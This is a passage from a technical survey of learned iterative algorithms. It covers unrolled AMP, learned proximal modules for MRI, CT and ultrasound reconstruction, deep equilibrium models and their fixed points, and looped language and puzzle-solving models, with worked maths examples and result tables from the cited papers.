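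Karan and colleagues suggest that $B$ learns to correct for finite problem size. On a small random matrix, AMP's behaviour differs noticeably from the average that state evolution describes, and $B$ can adapt to the one matrix used in training. The proof that Bayes AMP is the best first-order method doesn't rule out $B$ improving on it, even for large problems, because $B$ can depend on $A$ in ways that multiplying by $A$ and $A^\top$ can't reproduce. Only the broader conjecture, which covers all polynomial-time algorithms, would rule that out.

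The network with a trained $B$ also did far better than Bayes AMP on two non-Gaussian matrices, one made of rows of a random orthogonal matrix and one with a condition number of 1,091. Bayes AMP and ISTA both diverged on the second. Bayes AMP still did much worse than the network when given the learned $B$, which suggests that the learned denoisers and $B$ depend on each other. These results show that training can repair AMP where its assumptions fail, but a better classical algorithm might have done as well. Karan and colleagues did not compare the network with VAMP, whose theory covers the orthogonal case.

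Signals whose entries depend on each other also depart from the theory. For matrix recovery with only 10 entries, Karan and colleagues trained denoisers that process the whole vector at once. On a mixture of two Gaussians, the network's error was 0.69, against 1.88 for Bayes AMP. An answer of all zeros would score 1, so Bayes AMP had failed and was easy to beat. With independent entries of 1 and $-1$, the gap was much smaller: 0.65 for the network and 0.69 for Bayes AMP.

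In applications, designers may deliberately let the trained network depart from AMP. *Learned Digital Codes for Over-the-Air Computation in Federated Edge Learning* (2025) describes an unrolled AMP decoder for devices that send updates to a shared model over one radio channel. Training adjusts the residual's scale, the damping of each update, the assumed signal distribution and the codes that the devices transmit. The decoder stays stable where the assumptions of state evolution fail and the hand-designed versions of AMP do not converge. Because the codes make up the measurement matrix, training changes the problem as well as the algorithm, so Bayes AMP for the original matrix is no longer a reference for the learned values.

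## Image reconstruction: learned modules in place of proximal steps

For approximate message passing, theory determines which denoiser each layer should learn, so one can compare the trained denoiser with the correct one. This comparison isn't possible in image reconstruction, where each layer replaces the proximal operator of an unspecified regularizer with a neural network that processes the whole image. The full trained network can be minimizing a regularized objective only if this learned module is still the proximal operator of some function.

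### How a layer reconstructs an image

A scanner records measurements $y=Ax+\text{noise}$ of an image $x$. In MRI, $A$ computes some of the image's Fourier coefficients, and leaving most of them out shortens the scan. In CT, each measurement is the total absorption along one X-ray. In deblurring, $A$ is the blur. Many images fit the same measurements, so classical methods minimize

$$\tfrac12\|y-Ax\|^2+R(x),$$

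where the regularizer $R$ is small for plausible images. Proximal gradient descent is ISTA with a general $R$ instead of the Lasso's penalty:

$$x_{k+1}=\operatorname{prox}_{\eta R}\big(x_k-\eta A^\top(Ax_k-y)\big).$$

The inner step adjusts the image to fit the measurements better, and the proximal operator moves it towards plausible images. Since no formula describes what a knee or an artery looks like, designers replace the proximal operator with a neural network and train it on examples.

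*Deep Proximal Learning for High-Resolution Plane Wave Compounding* (Chennakeshava, Luijten and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to ultrasound. An ultrasound scanner can combine the echoes of several waves sent at different angles, but using more waves lowers the frame rate. The paper's five-layer network takes three images, each made with one 4 MHz wave, and learns to produce the image that 75 waves at 12 MHz would give. Each layer replaces the proximal operator with its own network of nine convolutional layers. The five-layer network produced better images than generic networks did.

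They also trained the measurement step, replacing $\eta A^\top$ and $I-\eta A^\top A$ with separate 3-by-3-pixel filters. If $A$ blurs over 3 by 3 pixels, $A^\top A$ generally blurs over 5 by 5, which a 3-by-3 filter cannot reproduce. In such a layer, neither the measurement step nor the module that replaces the proximal step has to match the source algorithm.

### When a module is a proximal operator

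The survey *Learned iterative networks* warns that without constraints on its weights, a learned module is not necessarily the proximal operator of any regularizer. It treats the optimization algorithm as a blueprint for the network's architecture and notes that the algorithm does not have to converge.

Gribonval and Nikolova (2020) proved that a continuous map $f$ is a proximal operator of some function if and only if it is the gradient of a convex function $\psi$. For a linear module $f(v)=Mv$, this means $M$ must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. *What's in a Prior?* (Fang, Buchanan and Sulam, 2023) builds on this result.

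A small example shows why a non-symmetric matrix fails. Suppose $f$ were the proximal operator of a smooth function $\varphi$. Then $z=f(v)$ would minimize $\tfrac12\|z-v\|^2+\varphi(z)$, and setting the gradient to zero gives $\nabla\varphi(z)=v-z$. Now take

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=M^{-1}z=\begin{pmatrix}2z_1-0.8z_2\\2z_2\end{pmatrix},$$

so that $\nabla\varphi(z)=(z_1-0.8z_2,\ z_2)$. We can find how much $\varphi$ rises between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ by adding up its slope along the way. If we first increase $z_1$ and then $z_2$, the rise is $0.5+0.5=1$. In the other order it is $0.5+(0.5-0.8)=0.2$. No function can rise by both amounts, so $\varphi$ does not exist. Changing the zero in $M$ to 0.2 makes the matrix symmetric, and both routes then give 0.43.

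Symmetry alone does not make a map a proximal operator. The map $f(v)=-0.5v$ leads to $\varphi(z)=-1.5z^2$, for which the point $z=-0.5v$ maximizes the objective $\tfrac12(z-v)^2+\varphi(z)$ instead of minimizing it. The map $f(v)=2v$ is the proximal operator of $\varphi(z)=-\tfrac14z^2$, but that function is not convex. To be the proximal operator of a convex function, a map must also never increase the distance between two inputs.

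For a nonlinear module, the same conditions apply to its Jacobian $J$, the matrix of its derivatives, at every image. For images of 320 by 320 pixels, $J$ has about ten billion entries, and ordinary training does nothing to make it symmetric. One can spot-check a trained module for symmetry without computing all of $J$ by comparing $u^\top Jw$ with $w^\top Ju$ for random images $u$ and $w$.

A module that fails this test may still work well, and repeating its layer may converge. The non-symmetric $M$ above shrinks every vector, so with $A=I$ and a step size of at most 1 the iteration converges to one point for each $y$. But no regularizer exists for which those points are the minimizers.

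### One function or fifteen

Modules that act on each number separately avoid the symmetry problem because their Jacobian is diagonal. For these modules, any continuous function that never decreases, such as soft-thresholding, is a proximal operator. *Learning the Proximity Operator in Unfolded ADMM for Phase Retrieval* (Vial, Magron and colleagues, 2022) uses this to keep a learned module interpretable.

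Vial and colleagues recover speech from the strength of each frequency over time, when the phases are missing. They start from ADMM, which splits a problem into simpler steps and keeps a running correction for the disagreement between them. One of these steps is a proximal operator, here for the mismatch between the estimated and measured strengths rather than for a regularizer. They replace it with a learned curve made of straight segments and restrict its weights so that the curve always rises. They can then use the trained weights to compute the mismatch function whose proximal operator is that curve.

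When all 15 layers share the same curve, the network is exactly 15 iterations of ADMM with one learned function measuring mismatch. If each layer has its own curve, there are 15 such functions, and the network as a whole minimizes none of them. The learned functions resembled a known family that includes the squared error, so training had not moved far from the usual choices.

On the training data, the version with separate curves matched about 150 iterations of ordinary ADMM, compared with 75 for the version with a shared curve. Vial and colleagues also ran the whole trained network repeatedly. After two passes, the version with separate curves was as good as ADMM after 1,500 iterations. Extra passes can therefore improve the result even when the layers have no common objective.

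### Running a reconstruction network for longer

In most results for images, though, networks get worse when they run past their trained depth. Gilton and colleagues found this in MRI, deblurring and reconstruction from random measurements, using networks whose layers all share the same weights. Running for fewer iterations than in training also hurt, but the paper shows the size of these drops only in plots. *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (2022), a survey, describes the same decline as typical of unrolled networks, which people rarely train for more than 20 iterations because of the memory it takes.

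Gilton and colleagues instead train a deep equilibrium model, computing the loss on the layer's fixed point, which is the image the iteration converges to. The table gives the results for proximal gradient descent. The plug-and-play method takes a network trained only to remove noise and inserts it into the algorithm without further training. Image quality is given as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where one more decibel means about 21% less squared error.

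| Task | Plug-and-play, run until it settles | Unrolled, at its trained depth | Equilibrium, run until it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deblurring faces, more noise | 29.77 | 31.64 | 31.87 |
| Deblurring faces, less noise | 35.25 | 36.92 | 37.84 |
| Faces from random measurements, a quarter as many as pixels | 27.79 | 29.65 | 31.51 |
| MRI with a quarter of the data | 31.56 | 32.49 | 33.66 |
| MRI with an eighth of the data | 28.45 | 30.97 | 31.02 |

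They also built versions from gradient descent and ADMM. Equilibrium training did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ADMM on the harder MRI task, where it did worse by 0.44 decibels.

The equilibrium model's advantage depends on how one computes the fixed point. It reached 33.66 decibels on MRI with Anderson acceleration, which combines several past iterates to reach the fixed point sooner. When it simply repeated the layer, it reached only 31.86, less than the unrolled network, and took about five times as long. This gap may come from different weights, because Gilton and colleagues changed the solver during training as well as testing, and different solvers should give the same image if they reach the same fixed point.

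Their convergence theorem for the proximal version limits how much the module's correction (its output minus its input) can vary. If two inputs differ by some distance, the corrections may differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance, where

$$\varepsilon<\frac{2\mu}{L-\mu}$$

and $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $A^\top A$. With $\mu=0.1$ and $L=1$, the limit is 0.22. In MRI with missing data, $\mu=0$ and the theorem doesn't apply at all, although the iterations still appeared to converge. *Memory-efficient model-based deep learning with convergence and robustness guarantees* (2022) makes the related objection that when $\mu$ is tiny compared with $L$, the condition forces $\varepsilon$ close to zero. Such a module makes nearly the same correction to every image. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a fixed point, since nothing in it makes the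 module's Jacobian symmetric.

### Objectives made for stopping early

A network can get worse with extra iterations even if every layer performs the algorithm exactly. Consider gradient descent with step size 0.5 on

$$f(z)=\tfrac12(z-c\,x)^2,$$

starting from zero, and suppose that training can change only $c$. After $K$ steps the output is $(1-0.5^K)\,c\,x$. If the target is $x$ and the network has two steps, training sets $c=4/3$, and the output is exactly right. A third step gives $1.17x$, and further steps approach $1.33x$. Each step still lowers the objective, but training has chosen an objective whose minimizer is a third too large, to make up for stopping early. With ten steps, $c$ would be 1.001 and the problem would almost vanish.

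Brauer and Lorenz (2023), in *Asymptotic analysis and truncated backpropagation for the unrolled primal-dual algorithm*, found this effect in a real task, restoring speech that had been rounded to 16 levels. The true signal must lie within half a level of the rounded one, and their method finds the signal in that range that minimizes $\|Kz\|_1$, where $K$ is a learned matrix. They kept the step sizes within the range for which the source algorithm converges, so for any learned $K$, the network ran a convergent algorithm on a convex problem.

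A network trained with 30 iterations had its lowest error when run for about 30. After 100,000 iterations, it had nearly solved the optimization problem it had learned, but its error was larger. Networks trained with 80 and 1,000 iterations also had their lowest errors near those numbers. Training with many iterations gave the lowest errors overall, both at the number of iterations used in training and near the optimum, but the learned problems took longer to solve. Brauer and Lorenz kept memory use from growing with the number of training iterations by computing the weight updates from the last iterate and 30 backward steps.

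In *An Optimal Control Approach to Early Stopping Variational Methods for Image Restoration*, Effland, Kobler and colleagues (2019) made the stopping time a trained parameter. Their network follows the gradient of an explicit objective, with a regularizer that is built from 48 learned filters and stays the same throughout the run. Training could have lengthened the run indefinitely, but the learned stopping time was always finite. Running the network far beyond that time smoothed away local patterns in denoised images and added ringing around edges in deblurred ones.

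In the denoising test, the stopping time also controlled how strongly the network smoothed. When Effland and colleagues adjusted it, a regularizer trained at one noise level did almost as well at other levels as regularizers trained for those levels. This worked less well for deblurring. An earlier method that fully minimized a learned objective reached about the same image quality without stopping early, but it needed much more computation.

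Even with a hand-designed objective, stopping early can give a better image. In one of their examples with total variation, a classical regularizer that penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, the image was best after 26 gradient steps. A drop in image quality is therefore weak evidence that training has damaged the algorithm, because the minimizer may not be the best image. Checking for damage requires tracking the objective itself, and so a module whose regularizer one can compute.

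### Exact proximal operators by construction

Fang, Buchanan and Sulam designed such a module, the learned proximal network. Instead of training $f$ directly and hoping that it is the gradient of a convex function, they train a convex function $\psi$ and use its gradient. The function is itself a neural network,

$$z_1=g(H_1v+b_1),\qquad z_k=g(W_kz_{k-1}+H_kv+b_k),\qquad \psi(v)=w^\top z_K+b,$$

in which the entries of $w$ and every $W_k$ must be non-negative, and $g$ is a smooth, convex function that never decreases. Sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, and applying $g$ keeps them convex, so $\psi$ is convex in $v$. The matrices $H_k$ can have any entries because they act directly on the input, and a linear function is always convex.

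The module outputs $f(v)=\nabla\psi(v)$, which ordinary backpropagation computes. Whatever weights training produces, $f$ is a proximal operator for every input. By contrast, the descent constraints on the earlier face-inpainting network hold only on average and only if training succeeds. The module can also represent essentially any continuous proximal operator.

One can then read out the regularizer $R$ with the formula

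$$R(f(v))=v^\top f(v)-\tfrac12\|f(v)\|^2-\psi(v).$$

To see that it works, take soft-thresholding of a single number. For $v>\theta$ we have $f(v)=v-\theta$ and $\psi(v)=\tfrac12(v-\theta)^2$, and the formula gives

$$v(v-\theta)-(v-\theta)^2=\theta(v-\theta)=\theta f(v),$$

which is the Lasso's penalty. To evaluate $R$ at a given image $x$, one first has to find the input $v$ for which $f(v)=x$. Fang and colleagues add a small multiple of $\|v\|^2$ to $\psi$ so that exactly one such input exists, and find it by minimizing $\psi(v)-x^\top v$, which is a convex problem.

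They trained the modules to remove Gaussian noise from images. They wanted each module to be a proximal operator, which returns the most probable clean image. This image best balances closeness to the noisy image against a low value of the regularizer, which is the negative logarithm of the images' probability density times the noise variance. Training with squared error would instead teach a module to return the average of the possible clean images, like the denoisers in Bayes AMP. They therefore used a loss that is almost constant unless the output is very close to the clean image, and during training they narrowed the range in which it varies.

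The choice of loss matters even though the module is always a proximal operator. For numbers drawn from a Laplace distribution, the correct operator is soft-thresholding. Training with squared or absolute error produced an exact proximal operator for the wrong regularizer, while training with the new loss produced one close to soft-thresholding. On handwritten digits, the learned $R$ rose as Fang and colleagues added noise, and it rose and then fell as they blended one digit into another. A convex regularizer cannot be higher for a blend than for both of the original images, so this module had learned a regularizer that convex designs cannot represent.

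### What the guarantee covers

Placed inside ADMM, the trained module gives a method that provably converges. The theorem requires a linear $A$, a multiplier between 0 and 1 on the term $\tfrac12\|v\|^2$ added to $\psi$, and an ADMM penalty parameter $\rho$ larger than the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$. It requires no limit on $\varepsilon$, and unlike Gilton and colleagues' theorem for the proximal version it covers MRI with missing data. The limit is a critical point of

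$$\tfrac12\|y-Ax\|^2+\rho R(x),$$

a point where the objective has no downward slope. It need not be the global minimum, because $R$ is usually not convex.

In ordinary ADMM, $\rho$ affects how fast the algorithm converges but does not change the objective. Here the trained module stays fixed, so a larger $\rho$ strengthens the regularizer. If the measurements have noise variance $s^2$ and the module was trained to remove noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the objective weights the data term and the regularizer as probability theory prescribes when $\rho\sigma^2=s^2$. Since $\rho$ also has a lower limit, the module must be trained on fairly weak noise to satisfy both conditions.

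Fang and colleagues train the module separately from the reconstruction, so its training doesn't depend on the number of iterations. If the module were trained inside an unrolled network, it would still be an exact proximal operator, but the effect that Brauer and Lorenz found could occur. The network would have a readable objective, but the minimizer of that objective might be worse than the network's output. If each layer had its own weights, the network would also have a separate regularizer for each layer, as the phase-retrieval network does.

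### The cost in quality

The exact module is at most slightly less accurate than other plug-and-play methods. In four tests on blurred faces, it came within 0.2 decibels of the best competitor, whose module is only approximately a proximal operator, and beat a standard unconstrained denoiser by 0.4 to 0.8 decibels, though these averages cover only 20 images. On CT scans, it reached 34.14 decibels, against 34.76 for a method trained for that scanner setup. The exact module's squared error was about 15% higher, but it also works with other setups without retraining.

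The 2026 version of *Learned iterative networks* directly tests how much image quality is lost when a network follows the algorithm more closely. Its networks reconstructed simulated CT images with ten iterations and nearly equal numbers of parameters. The network with a learned module in place of the proximal operator reached 30.91 decibels. A less constrained network, which receives the current image and the gradient separately and can combine them freely, reached 30.96. The difference is tiny, but the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. None of the modules had to be a proximal operator, so the test doesn't measure how much quality is lost by enforcing that guarantee. The paper does say that restricting a module enough to prove strong results usually lowers quality.

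The survey also describes a weakness that plug-and-play methods have even with an exact proximal operator. When a scan leaves out much of the data, the image has streaks and other artefacts that look nothing like Gaussian noise, so a module trained on Gaussian noise is poorly suited to them. Equilibrium models perform better here, closer to unrolled networks, because their training includes the measurement step. But they lack a readable regularizer unless the designer builds one in. *i-DEQ* (2026) describes them as still hard to use in practice because they need many iterations to reach the fixed point, and it still counts ordinary unrolled networks as competitive for image reconstruction.

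## Deep equilibrium models: whether the trained network reaches a fixed point

The equilibrium networks for images use a design that Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) introduced for text in *Deep Equilibrium Models*. They had noticed that when a network applies the same layer over and over, its state often changes less each time and seems to approach a fixed point. They therefore dropped the stack of layers and defined the output as the fixed point itself,

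$$z^\star=f_\theta(z^\star;\,x),$$

where $x$ is the input, $z$ the internal state and $\theta$ the layer's weights. A numerical solver finds $z^\star$.

The source algorithm here is the solver, which training cannot change because the same root-finding code runs before and after. Training changes the equation the solver must solve, and the new equation may have no solution, or several. For example, among layers that act on a single number, $z+x$ has no fixed point unless $x=0$, while $\tanh(2z)$ has three, at 0 and at about $0.96$ and $-0.96$. The layer $2z-x$, which appeared earlier in the network $(1,\,2,\,-1)$, has exactly one, at $x$, but each application of the layer doubles the distance to it. For a trained equilibrium model, one therefore has to check whether a fixed point exists, whether it is unique, and whether the solver reaches it.

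### Finding the fixed point and training through it

The solver searches for a state where $f_\theta(z;x)-z$ is zero. The simplest method is to repeat the layer, which works if the layer brings states closer together. Newton's method also uses the layer's slope, and for the layer $2z-x$ it finds the fixed point in one step from any start. In a large network the matrix of slopes is too big to invert, so Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which builds an approximate inverse from differences between successive steps. The solver stops when $f_\theta(z;x)-z$ is small enough or when it reaches its iteration limit.

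Ordinary training would have to work backwards through every solver step. Implicit differentiation avoids this. The fixed-point equation still holds after a small change in the weights, so one can differentiate both sides:

$$\frac{dz^\star}{d\theta}=J\,\frac{dz^\star}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the layer with respect to its state, at $z^\star$. Solving for $dz^\star/d\theta$ and applying the chain rule to the loss $\ell$ gives

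$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z^\star}\,(I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(z^\star;x)}{\partial\theta}.$$

For the layer $bz+cx$, the fixed point is $cx/(1-b)$. Its derivative with respect to $c$ is $x/(1-b)$, and the formula gives the same.

The formula does not depend on the path the solver took, so the computer does not have to store the intermediate states. This cut memory use by up to 88% in the language experiments. Training also cannot tune the layer to a particular number of steps, the way it did in the earlier two-layer example. If a single layer $bz+cx$ is trained on its fixed point, zero loss requires $c/(1-b)=1$, or $b+c=1$, which is the relation that gradient descent satisfies. But $b$ can take any value except 1, so training may also end at $2z-x$.

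The formula is correct only at a fixed point. If the solver stops early, training follows a gradient computed in the wrong place.

### The solver's work grows during training

Solvers often stop before reaching a fixed point, because fixed points become harder to find as training goes on. In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) report that by the end of training a model can need more than three times as many iterations to reach the same precision, even if it has a proof of convergence. They attribute this to training favouring deeper computation, which in an equilibrium model means slower convergence.

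The usual response is to cap the number of solver iterations. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with such a cap, the solver ended further and further from a fixed point as training progressed. The final network was about as accurate as one that did reach a fixed point, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Their remedy is a penalty on the Jacobian. Close to a fixed point, repeating the layer multiplies the remaining error by $J$, so repetition converges if the spectral radius of $J$, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, is below 1. The spectral radius takes a lot of computation, but it never exceeds the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A random vector $\epsilon$ with standard Gaussian entries gives an estimate of that norm, and the training loss becomes

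$$\ell+\gamma\,\frac{\|\epsilon^\top J\|^2}{d},$$

where $d$ is the size of the state and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The table shows the results and the number of times the solver evaluates the layer. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Task | No penalty | No penalty, stopped early | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 24.0 (30 evaluations) | 29.2 (12) | 24.9 (12) |
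| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 93.6% (17) | 89.1% (6) | 93.1% (6) |
| ImageNet, smaller model, accuracy | 75.4% (27) | not reported | 74.5% (14) |

Stopping the unpenalized models early makes their outputs much worse, so those outputs depend heavily on the later iterations. The penalty makes most of those iterations unnecessary with only a small loss of quality. However, Bai and colleagues concede that it only alleviates the growing instability. Too strong a penalty hurts accuracy, and some tasks need many iterations even with the penalty. For example, if each application of a layer combines pixels at most two apart, six applications cannot carry information further than 12 pixels.

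The penalty also applies only at the point the solver found, so it cannot rule out other fixed points. For example, the layer $\tanh(2z)$ has fixed points at $0.96$ and $-0.96$, with a slope of 0.17 at each. The penalty would be small at either one, and which one the solver reached would still depend on its starting point.

### Measuring path independence

Anil and colleagues asked whether networks learn to reach a single end state without being forced to, and whether this helps them solve harder problems than they were trained on. Their measure, the asymptotic alignment score, is the cosine similarity described earlier, averaged over the inputs. They run the network twice on each input, starting first from zeros and then from another input's final state.

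Another problem's final state is a good starting point for such a test because it biases the network towards a specific wrong answer. Cosine similarity allows comparison between networks whose states differ in size, but it doesn't measure any difference in length between two final states that point the same way.

Most of the experiments used two tasks. In the prefix-sum task, the network takes a string of bits and outputs 1 at each position where the number of ones so far is odd, and 0 elsewhere. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the correct output is 1, 1, 0, 1. The training strings had 32 bits and the test strings had up to 256. The layer combines only nearby positions, so longer strings need more iterations. In the other task, the network finds the path through a maze. The training set had 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9, and the test mazes were as large as 59 by 59.

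On both tasks, networks with higher scores solved more of the harder problems when given enough iterations. Prefix sums took 512 iterations, 16 times as many as the deepest network had in training. Networks with low scores got worse with extra iterations, even on problems the same size as those in training. The search for the worst possible starting points had the same outcome on 64-bit strings as on mazes. It reduced the accuracy of a network with a score of 0.62 from 67% to zero, while a network with a score of 0.99 stayed at 100%.

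A third factor could have caused both the high path-independence scores and the high accuracy, so Anil and colleagues changed path independence directly. They retrained 12 prefix-sum networks that differed in depth, learning rate and weight normalization. In one version, the network started from random noise instead of zeros on half of the training examples. In another, the number of iterations varied at random, from 3 to 63 for half of the networks and from 32 to 64 for the rest. Both changes raised the score and the accuracy, on training lengths and on longer strings. The last version penalized the network when different random starts led to similar final states, which lowered both.

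These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation, but each change may also affect accuracy in ways that don't involve path independence. Varying the number of iterations during training directly prepares the network for longer runs. The penalty pushes apart states that should encode the same answer, which could reduce accuracy even if path independence doesn't matter.

### Fixed points, small cycles and unfinished runs

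A network can have a fixed point that it did not reach during training. Some of the networks trained from random starts were trained with only six iterations and did poorly when run for six. When run for much longer, they solved the 32-bit strings perfectly and the 64-bit strings almost perfectly.

Two equilibrium models for mazes show the same thing. One was trained with the exact implicit gradient and the other with an approximation that takes less compute. The residual, $\|f_\theta(z;x)-z\|$, measures how far applying $f_\theta$ once more would move the state.

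| Gradient | Residual, 9 by 9 | Residual, 25 by 25 | Score, 9 by 9 | Accuracy, 9 by 9 | Accuracy, 25 by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.4 | 0.011 | 0.99 | 99.99% | 100% |
| Approximate | 11.83 | 0.016 | 0.96 | 99.96% | 99.88% |

The residuals are much smaller on the harder mazes, probably because the solver was allowed 400 iterations on those and only 40 on the small ones. If so, the residual of 11.83 is a result of the solver stopping early and is not evidence that there is no fixed point.

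The maze network that kept cycling is a different case, because more iterations would not have brought it to a fixed point. Plain repetition and Broyden's method led it into different cycles, yet it solved 99.98% of the mazes with one method and 99.97% with the other. The cycles were small, with residuals of 0.9% of the length of the state on 9-by-9 mazes, 0.49% on 13-by-13 and 1.5% on 25-by-25. The network never reached a fixed point, but it stayed close enough to one place that the answer did not change. On some prefix-sum strings the solver diverged instead, and both the score and the accuracy were low.

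The score was also higher on individual strings that the network got right. One could therefore use it to flag doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones, but it would not flag a wrong answer that the network reaches from every starting point.

### Architectures that guarantee a fixed point

The networks that Anil and colleagues studied are not constrained to have a single end state. Other designs restrict the layer so that the network has a single end state however it is trained, though the exact guarantee depends on the restriction.

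*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020) uses layers of the form $\sigma(Wz+Ux+b)$ and writes the matrix $W$ as

$$W=(1-m)I-P^\top P+Q-Q^\top,\qquad m>0.$$

The inequality $u^\top(I-W)u\ge m\|u\|^2$ holds for every vector $u$, whatever values $P$ and $Q$ take in training. If the activation $\sigma$ is the proximal operator of a convex function, as $\max(0,v)$ is, the layer has exactly one fixed point for every input. Operator-splitting methods, which generalize proximal gradient descent, converge to it with a suitable step size. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) states that they converge linearly.

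The guarantee does not cover simply repeating the layer. For example, the layer $\max(0,\,1-3z)$, where $W=-3$, has a fixed point at 0.25, but repeating it from 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A splitting method with step size 0.2 instead repeats $\max(0,\,0.2z+0.2)$, which from 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching the fixed point.

When $Q=0$, $W$ is symmetric and the fixed point minimizes a convex objective, as it does in ISTA. With a general $Q$, the fixed point is still unique but usually doesn't minimize such an objective. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues list 89.4% accuracy for a monotone network and 93.6% for an unrestricted equilibrium model. The unrestricted model has ten times as many parameters, so the restriction may account for only part of the gap.

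*Positive Concave Deep Equilibrium Models* (Gabor, Piotrowski and Cavalcante, 2024) requires the weights, inputs and states to be non-negative and the activation to be concave on non-negative numbers, like tanh (which also needs strictly positive inputs) or the sigmoid. Each layer then has exactly one non-negative fixed point for every permitted input, and simply applying the layer repeatedly converges to it geometrically from any non-negative start.

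When the state is a single number, the layer's curve starts above zero, bends downwards and levels off, so it can meet the line $f(z)=z$ only once. For example, the layer $\tanh(2z+0.1)$ has a slope of almost 2 near zero, but its only non-negative fixed point is at about 0.97. Its two other fixed points are negative, so the design excludes them. The drawback is that units cannot inhibit each other, because raising one entry of the state can never lower another entry at the next step. Gabor and colleagues found that their networks needed only a few iterations and that the number of iterations did not grow during training.

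The most direct approach is to make the layer a contraction, which means that it always multiplies the distance between two states by at most some $L<1$. Then there is exactly one fixed point, and repetition from any start closes in on it by at least a factor of $L$ per step. Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, bound $L$ by bounding every operation in an image classifier. They cap the size of the convolutions, flatten the activation function, replace additions with weighted averages, and no longer divide by the standard deviation when normalizing. The same bound guarantees convergence of the iteration that computes the gradient. They compared several bounds on CIFAR-10:

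| Model | Accuracy | Iterations at test time | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no bound | 93.23% | 18.0 | 1 |
| $L=14.43$ | 93.73% | 15.5 | 1.28 times |
| $L=1.0$ | 91.44% | 4.8 | 3.33 times |
| $L=0.03$ | 90.47% | 2.0 | 4.75 times |

The original model almost always ran for all 18 iterations allowed. Only the last of these models has the guarantee, and its error rate is 9.5% instead of 6.8%. With $L=0.03$, two iterations shrink the distance between any two states by a factor of more than 1,000. The fixed point is easy to reach because the state hardly affects the layer's output, and the model is close to an ordinary network with two passes.

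A bound can also be stricter than convergence requires. When Sato and Iiduka removed the cap on the convolutions in the model with $L=1.0$, accuracy rose to 91.94% and training became slightly faster.

### Looped models that solve puzzles

The hierarchical reasoning model, the Sudoku network discussed earlier, relies on a fixed point but does not solve for one. Its training rule replaces $(I-J)^{-1}$ in the gradient formula with the identity matrix. For the layer $bz+cx$, this replaces $1/(1-b)$ with 1, so the gradient is half its correct size at $b=0.5$ and a tenth of it at $b=0.9$. The rule assumes that the state has settled and that $J$ is small.

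*Less is More* (2025) objects that the model applies this rule after only four recursions, when part of its state is still far from settled. Ren and Liu attribute the model's instability on nearly finished puzzles to its training, which teaches every application of the module to solve a hard puzzle in one go but does little to teach it to leave a finished solution unchanged.

Training on partly solved puzzles restored the fixed points, but accuracy on hard puzzles rose only from 55.0% to 59.9%. It reached 96.9% when Ren and Liu also ran several saved versions of the network on copies of each puzzle with relabelled digits and took a vote over the answers. Most failures therefore seem to come from settling at the wrong fixed point. In one puzzle they mapped, the model found the solution within two steps from any start on one side of a boundary, and got stuck when it started on the other side.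 The number of broken Sudoku rules had a shallow local minimum at the wrong fixed point, as one would expect if the model were minimizing that number, but Ren and Liu call that conclusion premature.

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) trains such models to settle, using random starting states and added noise. The model trained with at most 16 iterations and kept improving when run for more, up to more than 1,000. It solved 99.8% of the hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary 64-layer network. Smaller residuals went with fewer errors, so Huang, Geng and Kolter could run the model from many random starts and use convergence to choose among the results. But they also describe puzzles on which a small residual does not indicate a correct answer, because the model has no correct end state or has wrong ones beside it.

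### Looped language models

Some language models repeat a block of transformer layers before they produce each word. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 256 mathematics problems and compared the state after each repetition with the state after 128. Three models (Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama) settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. Ouro is the only one that does not feed the input back in at every repetition. But in untrained networks, Ouro's arrangement of normalization layers prevented settling even with the input fed back in, so either the lack of repeated input or the normalization could be responsible.

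When a block settles, the layers inside it settle at different states. Every repetition then passes through the same sequence of states, so the block as a whole is still at a fixed point. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, reports that on some words the state instead orbits or drifts steadily, with the same pattern from different starting states. Blayney and colleagues found such behaviour to be rare.

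How often a trained network reaches a fixed point depends partly on the criterion. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a word's state as settled once a repetition changes it by less than 2%, and finds that later words can settle before earlier ones. This is a weak test of a fixed point, since a state that grew by just under 2% at every repetition would pass, yet nearly triple in 50 repetitions. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) cites models whose states keep moving after the individual steps have become small, and leaves open whether this movement is useful.

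Cycles can be harmful, unlike those in the maze network. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose predictions change as its state keeps cycling, so its answer depends on when the iteration stops.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that a looped language model's accuracy often peaks after some number of repetitions and then collapses with more. They combine a penalty on the spectral radius with a random number of repetitions during training, much like the remedies from 2021 and 2022. This substantially reduces the decline on difficult mathematics but does not remove it. *Solve the Loop* (2026) returns to the original equilibrium design and iterates until the residual is small.

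### What a unique fixed point leaves open

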